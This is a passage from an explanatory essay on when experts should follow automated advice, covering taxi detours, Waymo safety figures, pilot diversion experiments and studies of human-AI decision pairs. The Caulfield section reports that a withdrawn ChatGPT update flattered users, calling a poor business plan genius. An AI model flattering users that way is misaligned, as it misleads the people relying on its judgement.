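| Metered airport trips, nearly all to or from LaGuardia | 10.1 miles | Metered | 8% |
| Between Manhattan and JFK airport | 18.7 miles | Flat $52 | Under 1% |

This pattern matches the drivers' financial incentives. The meter charged 50 cents for each fifth of a mile, so a driver who added 8 percent to a ten-mile trip earned about $2 more. A detour on the way to JFK earned nothing and delayed the next fare. In Manhattan, trips were short and new passengers were easy to find, so drivers had little reason to take a longer route.

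Worse navigation might seem a more charitable explanation, since Uber drivers used GPS and most taxi drivers did not. But trips to JFK are longer than trips to LaGuardia and also involve crossing the river, so drivers who were simply getting lost should have lost at least as much distance there. The gap on metered airport trips was also larger for passengers from outside New York, at 8.9 percent against 7 percent for locals. (The researchers had to guess where taxi passengers lived from the billing address of the matched Uber passenger.)

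Another possibility is that taxi drivers knew longer routes that were quicker. Liu and colleagues checked this between Midtown Manhattan and LaGuardia by matching taxis with other taxis. Drivers who took the longest of the three usual routes spent 5 percent more time than those who used the Midtown Tunnel. But they were 6 percent faster than drivers on the shortest route, a busy bridge without a toll, so a longer route was not always bad for the passenger. However, the drivers who made this trip most often were also the most likely to take a longer and slower route than a colleague, which is hard to explain by ignorance.

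In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2018) estimated the detour at 7.4 percent and the total cost at 150 passenger hours a day. They also followed 1,892 taxi drivers who moved to Uber and found that they stopped making detours after the move. Uber provided the data and employed Dowlatabadi, so some caution is warranted, although favourable choices in the analysis could not easily have produced the contrast between the two airports. Across all the matched pairs, taxis took about 5 percent less time than Uber cars, probably because taxi drivers drove faster, since a taxi meter in moving traffic charges for distance and not for time.

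The study shows that experts can use their discretion to benefit themselves. It is weaker evidence for taking that discretion away, because Uber drivers were also free to ignore the GPS. Uber differed in that passengers could see the recommended route and complain. Passengers rated 73.5 percent of Uber trips, and Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route. Taxi passengers complained about one trip in 6,356. An employer worried about self-serving overrides could therefore try checking them before banning them. Automatic systems can also serve someone else's interests. For example, a company that chooses the route could favour roads that pass its advertisers.

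### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in American cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

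Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The figures to March 2026 cover 220.6 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 50 or so for human drivers over the same distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's September update covers 271 million miles and puts the reduction in injury crashes at 841. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the new figure for serious crashes.

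The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the results, which still strongly favour Waymo, though by a smaller margin.

| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes per million miles, Waymo | Crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference |
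|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 220.6 million | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% fewer |
| Waymo, any injury | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| Insurance Institute, from TechSpot | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

Results may also vary by city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception in the institute's study, but Waymo's own figures show 79 percent fewer injury crashes there.

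Waymo's estimate for human drivers covers ordinary streets and leaves out freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow. The company adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. It also compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk or tired. It says there are no suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so nobody can tell from these figures how much safer its cars are than a sober professional driver.

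Hubbard notes that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. If that were true everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.4 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board, still well below the 3.9 for human drivers.

The larger problem with comparing Waymo to a satnav is that crash rates mostly measure how safely a car is driven, not how well its route is chosen. A computer that is never distracted may be much safer at a junction than a London taxi driver without being any better at choosing a route. Waymo's record is good evidence that a machine can take over a whole task from the average person, but it doesn't show whether an expert driver should follow a satnav.

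### Unusual cases, blame and taking back control

A system that performs well on average can still perform badly in rare situations. Branwen accepts that unusual cases, regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the spread of automatic systems, and mentions failures that affect a whole fleet at once. These can happen because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, while human drivers make different ones. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the staff fell behind because so many cars asked at once. A critic of automation can argue that the software was not ready for a blackout, though Branwen could reply that the cars were waiting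 for people to confirm what to do.

Speed can make such failures expensive. In 2012 a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital lost over $400 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen finds this unsurprising, because a firm that profits from trading at that speed cannot have people check each order, and its staff then struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

Responsibility is harder to assign when software decides, but having a person supervise it does not always solve the problem. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to watch the road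 and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. Prosecutors charged her and not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a car drive itself for hours and be ready to act within seconds. Under that arrangement, she alone bore the criminal blame. If a company removes the driver altogether, it at least cannot shift the blame to an employee at the wheel.

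Even attentive people need time to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. Those who had been reading took a median of about six seconds, and some took around twenty. At 110 km/h, a car covers over 180 metres in six seconds. If the system decides until something goes wrong, the expert therefore has to do the most demanding work with little time to prepare.

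Mistakes about routes are easier to correct, because a driver who distrusts the satnav can turn off at the next junction or pull over and look at a map. Waymo avoids having to switch control to a person in the car by never asking its passengers to drive. A driverless car that can't handle a situation can stop and wait for help, even if it blocks the street. An automatic system that replaced an airliner's pilots would have to handle every emergency until the plane was on the ground, because a plane can't stop in mid-air.

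## The case for tools that inform without recommending

When a thunderstorm blocks an airliner's route, the pilots have to find another one while the plane keeps flying towards the storm. Some researchers want software to show pilots the weather, the fuel and the airports within reach, and leave them to work out a new route from there. They think it is a mistake for software to start with a finished answer, whether it chooses the route itself or recommends one and lets the pilots decide.

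### Reasoning forwards and backwards

A person who reasons forwards starts from the situation, lists and compares the options, and then chooses one. A person who reasons backwards starts from a proposed answer and looks for reasons to accept or reject it.

In the roadworks example, an app recommends route A to a driver who saw a notice about roadworks the day before. A driver who reasons backwards from the recommendation checks the screen for problems with A and finds none, because the app has no record of the closure. A driver who has to think through the roads one by one is more likely to remember the notice.

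*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to pilots who have to divert to another airport. Many airlines train their pilots in a procedure called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). The dash is a pause for reflection before the decision. Software that recommends an airport helps only with the decision. The pilot then has to either go back over the facts, options and risks to check the recommendation, or skip those steps. Pilots can also usually only accept or reject a recommendation, which makes it hard to combine with other knowledge.

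The alternative is process support, which helps with the steps that lead to a decision, such as by flagging a wet runway, without recommending a decision. Zhang and colleagues describe two medical examples. One is a program that guides pathologists to the parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without revealing how it classified them. Its designers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly sure that the rest is clear. The other is a proposed redesign of a tool that gives doctors a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The new version would suggest which laboratory tests would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty.

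A satnav could show how many cars have recently driven along each road, so that drivers can judge how far to trust the lack of a warning there.

### Caulfield's map

Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge information online, makes a similar argument about chatbots in *AI Is Not Your Friend* (Caulfield, 2025). *The Atlantic* published the essay after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The chatbot had reportedly told one person that a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius.

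Caulfield thought that chatbots offering opinions at all was a bigger problem than their flattery, and that toning down the flattery wouldn't fix it. He proposed the rule "no answers from nowhere", under which a chatbot would pass on only the views, theories and practices of people it can identify. If someone asked about a business idea, it could explain what an investor would probably worry about, link to published sources, and give examples of good ideas that investors had wrongly rejected. For a haiku, it could explain how a formalist and an experimental poet would each see it. Early chatbots couldn't trace their answers to sources, but by 2025 chatbots could search the web and cite what they found.

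Caulfield compares this to a traditional map, which shows how streets and neighbourhoods fit together and lets people discover other ways through them. Turn-by-turn directions show only the next step. He accepts that limitation for driving, because reading a paper map in traffic is dangerous, but objects to it when people are looking for information and ideas.

The essay offers no evidence that people make better decisions this way. A chatbot that reports what investors think must still choose which investors to include, and a flattering chatbot could choose the ones who would like the plan. Caulfield's exception for driving also makes his idea hard to apply to emergencies, since a pilot with a dying passenger has little more time to study a map than a driver in traffic. Two groups of researchers have tested how airline pilots make decisions with and without recommendations.

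### Thirty pilots and four storms

In the early 1990s, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues) compared three versions of a program for changing a plane's route in flight. Layton, Smith and McCoy published the results in *Human Factors* in 1994 as *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*.

The program displayed a map of the United States with the plane's position, the current weather and a forecast for an hour later. Ten pilots used each version:

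- **Sketching:** Pilots drew their own routes by clicking from one navigation point to the next. The program calculated the best altitudes, the arrival time and the remaining fuel.
- **On request:** Pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic:** Pilots had both of these tools, but the program also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. The suggested route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

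The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They thought aloud as they worked through the same four cases in the same order.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago | The program's route, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A slower route to the south | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
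| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | A risky route to the east, which the automatic version suggested | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The program's route to the north | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In Case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who drew their own routes kept further away from it. As they drew, they had to choose between turning towards Chicago, close to the storm, and staying north for longer. They zoomed in, saw how near the storm was and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the program's complete route on the national map, saw that it avoided the storm and accepted it.

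This fits the theory that a finished answer discourages people from thinking about the situation. It does not show that the sketching pilots chose better, because the researchers considered all the northern routes reasonable. Two of the sketching pilots also left the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel. Layton and colleagues admit they hadn't expected the sketching pilots to choose the wider route. They had also overlooked the uncertainty of the forecast, like the pilots who saw the program's suggestion.

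Case 2 is the best evidence for recommendations. The northern and southern detours were about equally long, but the southern one looked shorter because the storm to the south looked smaller. There was also a tailwind to the north and a headwind to the south. The four sketching pilots who went south chose routes that took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel.

The program had a wind display, but three of the ten sketching pilots never opened it. Seven of the ten pilots with the on-request version didn't open it either, yet nine of those ten still went north, as the program suggested. Information helps only the people who look at it, whereas a good recommendation can also help those who don't.

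### When the suggestion was bad

Smith and colleagues designed Case 3 to find out what pilots do with bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and some reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet higher than the plane could fly. The program treated the forecast as certain. When it had to avoid all turbulence and rain, it found a route to the east between two severe storms that might well have grown and merged. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the program found a better route to the west.

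Four pilots with the automatic version took the eastern route, as did one with only the sketching tools. The researchers based their statement that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan on these counts, and they did not report a significance test for the difference. If the two versions had the same effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 15 percent of the time.

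Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three with the on-request version, so they were not simply obeying the tool. Several planned a western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They then went back to the suggested route without considering that its forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Smith and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. The suggestion gave pilots something to fall back on when they found a fault in their own plan.

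Drawing a route did not always lead to a sensible choice either. The sketching pilot who went east kept choosing whichever next point seemed safer and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another planned a route all the way round the eastern side of the storms, which used 24 percent more fuel than the better western route.

Case 4 had no clear right answer. Flying north of a single storm near Dallas took 3 minutes less and used about 2 percent less fuel than flying south of it, but the storm was moving north-east. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. The version of the program they used made no clear difference to their choice. The pilots had the same information but disagreed about how much extra safety was worth 3 minutes, which is a good reason to let them work out alternatives of their own.

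Whether an airline should want automatic suggestions depends on how often they are bad. In Case 2, four of the ten sketching pilots lost 8 minutes each, an average of 3.2 minutes across the ten, and nobody with automatic suggestions did. In Case 3, the suggestions led three more pilots in ten to take the risky route between the storms. If one route change in 100 were like Case 3 and the other 99 were like Case 2, automatic suggestions would save about 317 minutes per 100 changes and put an extra 0.3 flights on the risky route. The airline would save less than 18 hours of flying for each additional flight it put at risk. These figures come from only ten pilots per version, but they show why a tool that usually helps may still not be worth using.

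Smith and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the program would find the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. The pilot wouldn't have to search a huge number of possible paths, but would still have to think about which side was safer. The researchers warned that pilots might focus on the routes shown and miss a better one.

### The repeat with dispatchers

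Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help to plan and reroute flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) draws on the experiments with both dispatchers and pilots. It concludes that a recommendation that appears early in people's own work on a problem can change how they see the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

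The usual protection against faulty software is to have an expert make the final decision. These results suggest that this protection is weaker when the expert sees the software's answer first, because the answer can affect the judgement meant to check it.

Some programs do recommend routes to dispatchers. The magazine Aerospace America reports that one of them, Flyways, often suggests options dispatchers might not have considered, and that people tend to stick with familiar routes. A weather display would not necessarily lead a dispatcher to the unfamiliar route. When a dispatcher rejects a suggestion, Flyways also prompts the dispatcher for a reason and uses the answer to improve, so the software can incorporate what the dispatcher knows.

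### Four ways to help a pilot divert

Zhang and colleagues ran a closer test of process support with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone at a simulator of an Airbus A320. A tablet beside it listed the surrounding airports, with their runways, weather and operational information, the time needed to reach them and the fuel that would remain. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

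- **No AI:** The pilot saw the plain list once an emergency began.
- **Recommendations:** When an emergency began, the software ranked the airports and recommended up to three. It marked possible problems in yellow or red.
- **Hints:** The list was available throughout the flight, with possible problems in yellow or red but no recommendations. In an emergency, the software adjusted the hints to the type of emergency.
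- **Both:** The pilot saw hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

All 32 pilots faced the same three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva, and 30 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the software's top recommendation. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software favoured Casablanca, although four other pilots who had helped prepare the study said they would rather stay in Europe. Thirty-one pilots, including seven of the eight who had no AI, chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer.

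The third emergency tested whether pilots relied too much on the software. About an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land in Hamburg, a power cut closed the airport. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But many other planes bound for Hamburg would also want to land there, and Hanover had filled up in the real incident behind the scenario. The software did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the list. If a pilot said they would ask air traffic control about traffic in Hanover, the researchers replied that the airport was running out of room, so the pilots only had to think of the problem.

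| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to overlook the traffic and choose Hanover as pilots with no AI. If recommendations had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But with eight pilots in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 39 times). Pilots with hints were four times as likely to make the mistake (0.56 to 28), and pilots with both were three times as likely (0.39 to 23). Either of these differences could easily be due to chance.

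Four of the pilots given hints made the mistake, compared with six of those given recommendations. If hints and recommendations had the same effect, a gap at least this large in favour of hints would still appear about 30 percent of the time, so the study does not show that informing is better than recommending.

The pilots' reasons make hints look even less impressive. Only three pilots with hints avoided Hanover because of traffic, compared with two with recommendations. The version with both did as well on this measure as the plain list. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover without AI preferred Berlin because it was closer. The experiment gives some reason to worry about recommendations on their own, but little reason to think removing them solves the problem.

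### When a hint works like a recommendation

The hints may have done poorly partly because of their colour. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, which the software marked in red. Pilots with the plain list saw the same information and either briefly dismissed it or didn't mention it. Many of the pilots with AI also thought the wet runways were unimportant, but they found the red hard to ignore. One pilot with hints said red "doesn't look so good" and that this was why they had considered Hanover.

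The red mark had some of the same effect on that pilot as advice to avoid Berlin would have had. Designers who highlight facts have to decide which ones matter and how much, and they can get this wrong. A bad hint may also be harder to notice than a bad recommendation, because a pilot who is wary of advice may treat a coloured mark as a plain fact.

A tool without highlights, however, can make important information hard to find. Six of the pilots found the amount of information overwhelming, and 14 said the colours helped them spot possible problems quickly. The designers of the earlier flight-planning program also worried about how much data it displayed. Some of their pilots planned the first part of a flight from the forecast when they should have used the current weather, apparently without realising which one was on the screen.

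### Decisions that pilots prepare in advance

Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to take longer with hints than with recommendations, but they found no sign of this. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than pilots with the plain list (confidence interval from 4 seconds slower to 174 seconds faster). Pilots with hints were 99 seconds faster (10 to 188), and pilots with both were 119 seconds faster (30 to 208). The intervals are again wide, and the differences between the three AI versions could be due to chance.

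In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, although the interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Many of them had used the hints during normal flight to plan where they would go in an urgent emergency, and had already settled on Casablanca. When the software recommended Casablanca, it only confirmed their plan. Pilots who had recommendations but no hints had prepared less, so they had to check the advice before using it.

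This suggests a way around Caulfield's problem of reading a map in traffic. Pilots can study the map during quiet periods and use a recommendation as a quick check when time is short. A delivery driver could do the same by looking over the day's route before leaving the depot.

However, this preparation helps only if the emergency resembles the one the pilot prepared for. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the plane had moved and they had to look at the options again. Before the Hamburg closure, most had been thinking about where to land in a hurry, but they then needed a suitable airport near Hamburg and were under no time pressure. Decision times in that scenario did not differ clearly between the versions.

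Thirty of the 32 pilots thought the software's main benefit was quick access to a lot of information that they normally have to collect from several sources. Even the version without AI provided this. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. A good display may therefore be more useful than either hints or recommendations, at least where gathering the facts is the hardest part of the decision.

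Pilots could also change the criteria behind the recommendations. Some relaxed a limit they thought was unimportant to see whether their preferred airport would then appear. One pilot reconsidered his choice because he couldn't get the software to recommend it. A display that only informs would not have given him this check. Using recommendations this way also involves forward reasoning, because the pilot needs his own answer before he can compare it with the software's.

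The study has other limits. Real airliners have two pilots, and a colleague might have thought of the traffic. All but two of the participants were first officers, who are junior to captains. The study also used a Hamburg scenario designed to make the software's advice poor, so the result shows how pilots respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

### Making people think first

One pilot in the study compared recommendations to the way a captain and a first officer make decisions. If the captain names a preferred airport first, the first officer will probably agree. A careful captain keeps quiet until the first officer has given an opinion, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Several pilots suggested that software should likewise show its recommendation only after the pilot had reached a decision.

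Cognitive forcing is a design that makes users think before they see or accept advice. The software can ask for the user's own answer first, delay its recommendation, or make users wait before they move on to the next task. It still gives a recommendation, but people have time to reason forwards before they see it.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several of these designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition"), but people who dislike it may be the ones who most need prompting.

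The delay can also slow work down. If a dispatcher has to approve 200 delivery routes, a 30-second wait before each recommendation adds 100 minutes to the job. Zhang and colleagues also point out that users get no help from the software while they work out their own answer. Hints during normal flight avoid this problem because they support pilots who are still forming a plan.

A reasoning cue is a lighter form of the same idea, in which the software reminds users of something they may have forgotten. Some of the pilots suggested that the software could propose additional criteria after they had entered their own. A cue can be useful even when the software lacks the relevant data. In the Hamburg scenario, a program with no traffic information could still have displayed the question "How many other planes are diverting?", and the pilots already knew enough to see why that mattered.

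### Advice that changes with the user

More recent designs keep the recommendation but present it differently. One method splits the advice by data source, so that users can see where the sources agree or conflict. This gives users more to reason about than a single answer, but it can also give them false confidence. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, agreement between photographs and specifications had this effect even though it was meaningless.

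Buçinca, Gajos and other researchers built a system that adjusts how much help it gives each person on each question. According to Harvard's engineering school, the system can show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold its answer, depending on the person's skill at the task, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from feedback which actions lead to the best results. They trained some versions to make people's immediate decisions more accurate and others to help people learn the task.

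The researchers tested the system in two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the task, in which participants choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. One such person is Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who is obese, gets little exercise and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. He prefers individual indoor activities and has access to a gym. The researchers designed the task with an expert in human movement so that it resembled a doctor's choice of treatment but was simple enough for people without medical training.

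In both experiments, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the version trained for accuracy than with a conventional system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together also did better than either alone. These results support part of the case against recommendations, because the accuracy-trained version sometimes withheld its answer. But it showed full recommendations when it had learned that they would help, so the results don't support withholding every recommendation.

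It is unclear whether this would work for professionals. The participants were laypeople who lacked the years of training and private knowledge that make an airline pilot's judgement valuable. A pilot might also object to software that withholds an answer it has found. If no recommendation appeared in an emergency, the pilot would have to guess whether the software had found no suitable airport or was withholding one to make them think.

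## Does an expert with a tool do better than either alone?

A designer can show a recommendation, delay it or withhold it, and each choice changes which of the tool's answers people accept. To find out whether people and software do better together than either does alone, researchers have to count both the gains and the losses when people don't follow the tool's answers.

### The override sum

Suppose that every decision turns out either right or wrong. Then

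joint successes = tool's successes + errors repaired − successes spoiled.

When an expert overrides a tool's advice, the number of correct answers rises if the advice was wrong and the expert is right, falls if the advice was right and the expert is wrong, and stays the same if both are wrong.

Suppose a tool gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. An expert who corrects 45 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 70 of its correct decisions gets 875 right, fewer than the tool alone. A colleague who corrects 40 errors and wrongly overrides 20 correct decisions gets 920 right, even though she caught fewer of the tool's errors.

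Suppose two experts would each get 800 right without the tool, and the tool alone gets 900 right. With the tool, one expert gets 875 right and the other gets 920. Both improve, but only the second result shows complementarity, which means that the person and tool together do better than either alone. A hospital that only compared its doctors with and without the software would be pleased with 875 and would not discover that the software does better alone.

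An accurate tool makes few errors for an expert to correct, and the expert may wrongly override some of its many correct answers. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the share of its errors that the expert corrects must be nine times the share of its correct answers that they spoil, just to match the tool alone. For a tool with accuracy *a*, the required ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*).

| Tool's accuracy | Ratio needed to break even | Most that overrides could add per 1,000 decisions |
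|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 300 |
| 90% | 9 | 100 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 |

As a tool improves, its users need better judgement about when to override it, and they have less to gain from overriding it. This fits the history of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computer programs. The human contribution became less valuable as the programs got stronger.

### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

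Taxi drivers are convenient for studying whose results a tool will improve, because they all do much the same job and it is easy to measure how quickly they find passengers. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues studied 520 drivers in Yokohama, Japan, who could use an app called AI Navi for free for most of December 2019 (*AI, Skill, and Productivity*, 2022; final version in *Management Science*, 2025).

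AI Navi helps drivers of empty taxis find passengers. It uses recent driving records to predict where people will want a taxi, and suggests the route most likely to lead to a passenger. These drivers spent more than half of their working time searching and earned a share of the fares, so they had good reason to want shorter searches.

Searches averaged 15.6 minutes when drivers had the app on and 11.7 minutes when they had it off. But drivers tended to switch it on when business was slow, so the difference partly reflects how busy they were.

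To separate the app's effect from that of local demand, the researchers compared searches by the same driver and adjusted for the part of the city and each hour of the trial. After these adjustments, the usual demand at that place and time no longer predicted whether a driver had the app on.

As a further check, the researchers estimated the app's effect using the place where the previous passenger got out. The passenger chooses that place, and drivers switched the app on sooner in areas they did not know well, so drop-off points create some variation in app use that does not depend on the driver's own guess about demand. With this method, the researchers estimated an effect of 4.7 percent, close to their main estimate of 5.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval: about 1 to 9 percent).

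The researchers then ranked the drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in October and November, before the trial.

| Drivers | Cut in search time with AI Navi |
|---|---|
| Least skilled third | 7.4% |
| Middle third | 6.1% |
| Most skilled third | About 0% |

The app narrowed the gap between the top and bottom thirds of drivers by about 14 percent. It saved a less skilled driver roughly a minute per search.

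The more skilled half of drivers took 64 percent of the suggested routes and the less skilled half took 62 percent, so ignoring the suggestions is unlikely to explain why skilled drivers gained nothing. More likely, the app gave them information they already had. It also left out other parts of the job. Good drivers stop at the front of the queue at a red light, where people on the pavement can see them, and they avoid driving just behind another empty taxi.

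AI Navi shortens searches by 5 percent across all drivers but barely helps the best ones, so a company that tested it on its whole workforce could overestimate its value to its best drivers. Anyone who wants to sell a tool to experts should therefore test it on experts. The tool also needs to contain information they don't already have, and a forecast based on the ordinary pattern of trade may not. In the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), Hitoshi Shigeoka, one of the researchers, suggests that the finding may extend to paralegals who review contracts and pathologists who look for malignant cells.

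The study did not measure how well the tool performs alone, which the override calculation requires. No taxis followed AI Navi on every search, so the skilled drivers may have been better than the app or only as good. The estimate for the top third of drivers is also imprecise, because drivers used the app on just 5 percent of all searches.

An expert on one case can be close to a beginner on the next. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a small study in which nine primary care doctors wrote care plans and could revise them after reading an AI system's recommendations. Their adherence to medical guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70 percent. On cases that would normally go to a specialist, it doubled from 30.2 to 60.4 percent. The doctors left their plans unchanged in 22.1 percent of the ordinary clinic cases and 7.5 percent of the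 specialist ones. The starting scores probably understate what the doctors knew, since busy doctors write short notes and leave out steps they would take anyway.

Practice can also remove a tool's benefit. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts without help improved from 75.1 percent correct to 82.7 percent between two rounds of experiments. In the later round, AI assistance that supplied only evidence, which had worked best before, no longer made a detectable difference.

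### Hundreds of experiments

Some experiments measure how well a person performs alone, how well an AI performs alone, and how well the two perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines experiments on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Both reviews express differences in standard deviations to make measures such as test scores and error rates comparable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

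| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Both reviews reach this conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

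The averages in the earlier review combine two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. The participants for both tasks came from the same pool, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each.

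| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By overriding the AI, the bird-watchers corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. The people who judged hotel reviews introduced 4 more errors per 100 answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed. Someone who is better than the AI can match their own score by ignoring it, so its advice can hurt them only if they accept it when it is wrong. But someone who is worse than the AI has to accept nearly all of its advice just to match it.

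This is encouraging for experts who are better than the tool, but less encouraging for the tasks where people most often use AI to make decisions. In the earlier review, combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as possible diagnoses. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, although this could be due to chance.

The losses may be slightly overstated. Both reviews compare the pair with either the person or the AI, whichever scored higher in that experiment, and the higher of two uncertain scores tends to be inflated by luck. Many experiments also give people no chance to use tacit knowledge. If the person and the AI see the same photograph of a bird and nothing else, the person has no extra information like the blocked loading bay.

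The 2026 figure for complementarity is less secure than one based on all 1,955 results would be, because only 171 of them, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents also did nearly all the paper searching and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a separate AI system found no wrong numbers in another 30. They still call for larger independent checks.

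In the 2026 review, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. The researchers caution that this is a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. The earlier review found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance.

### Trials with doctors

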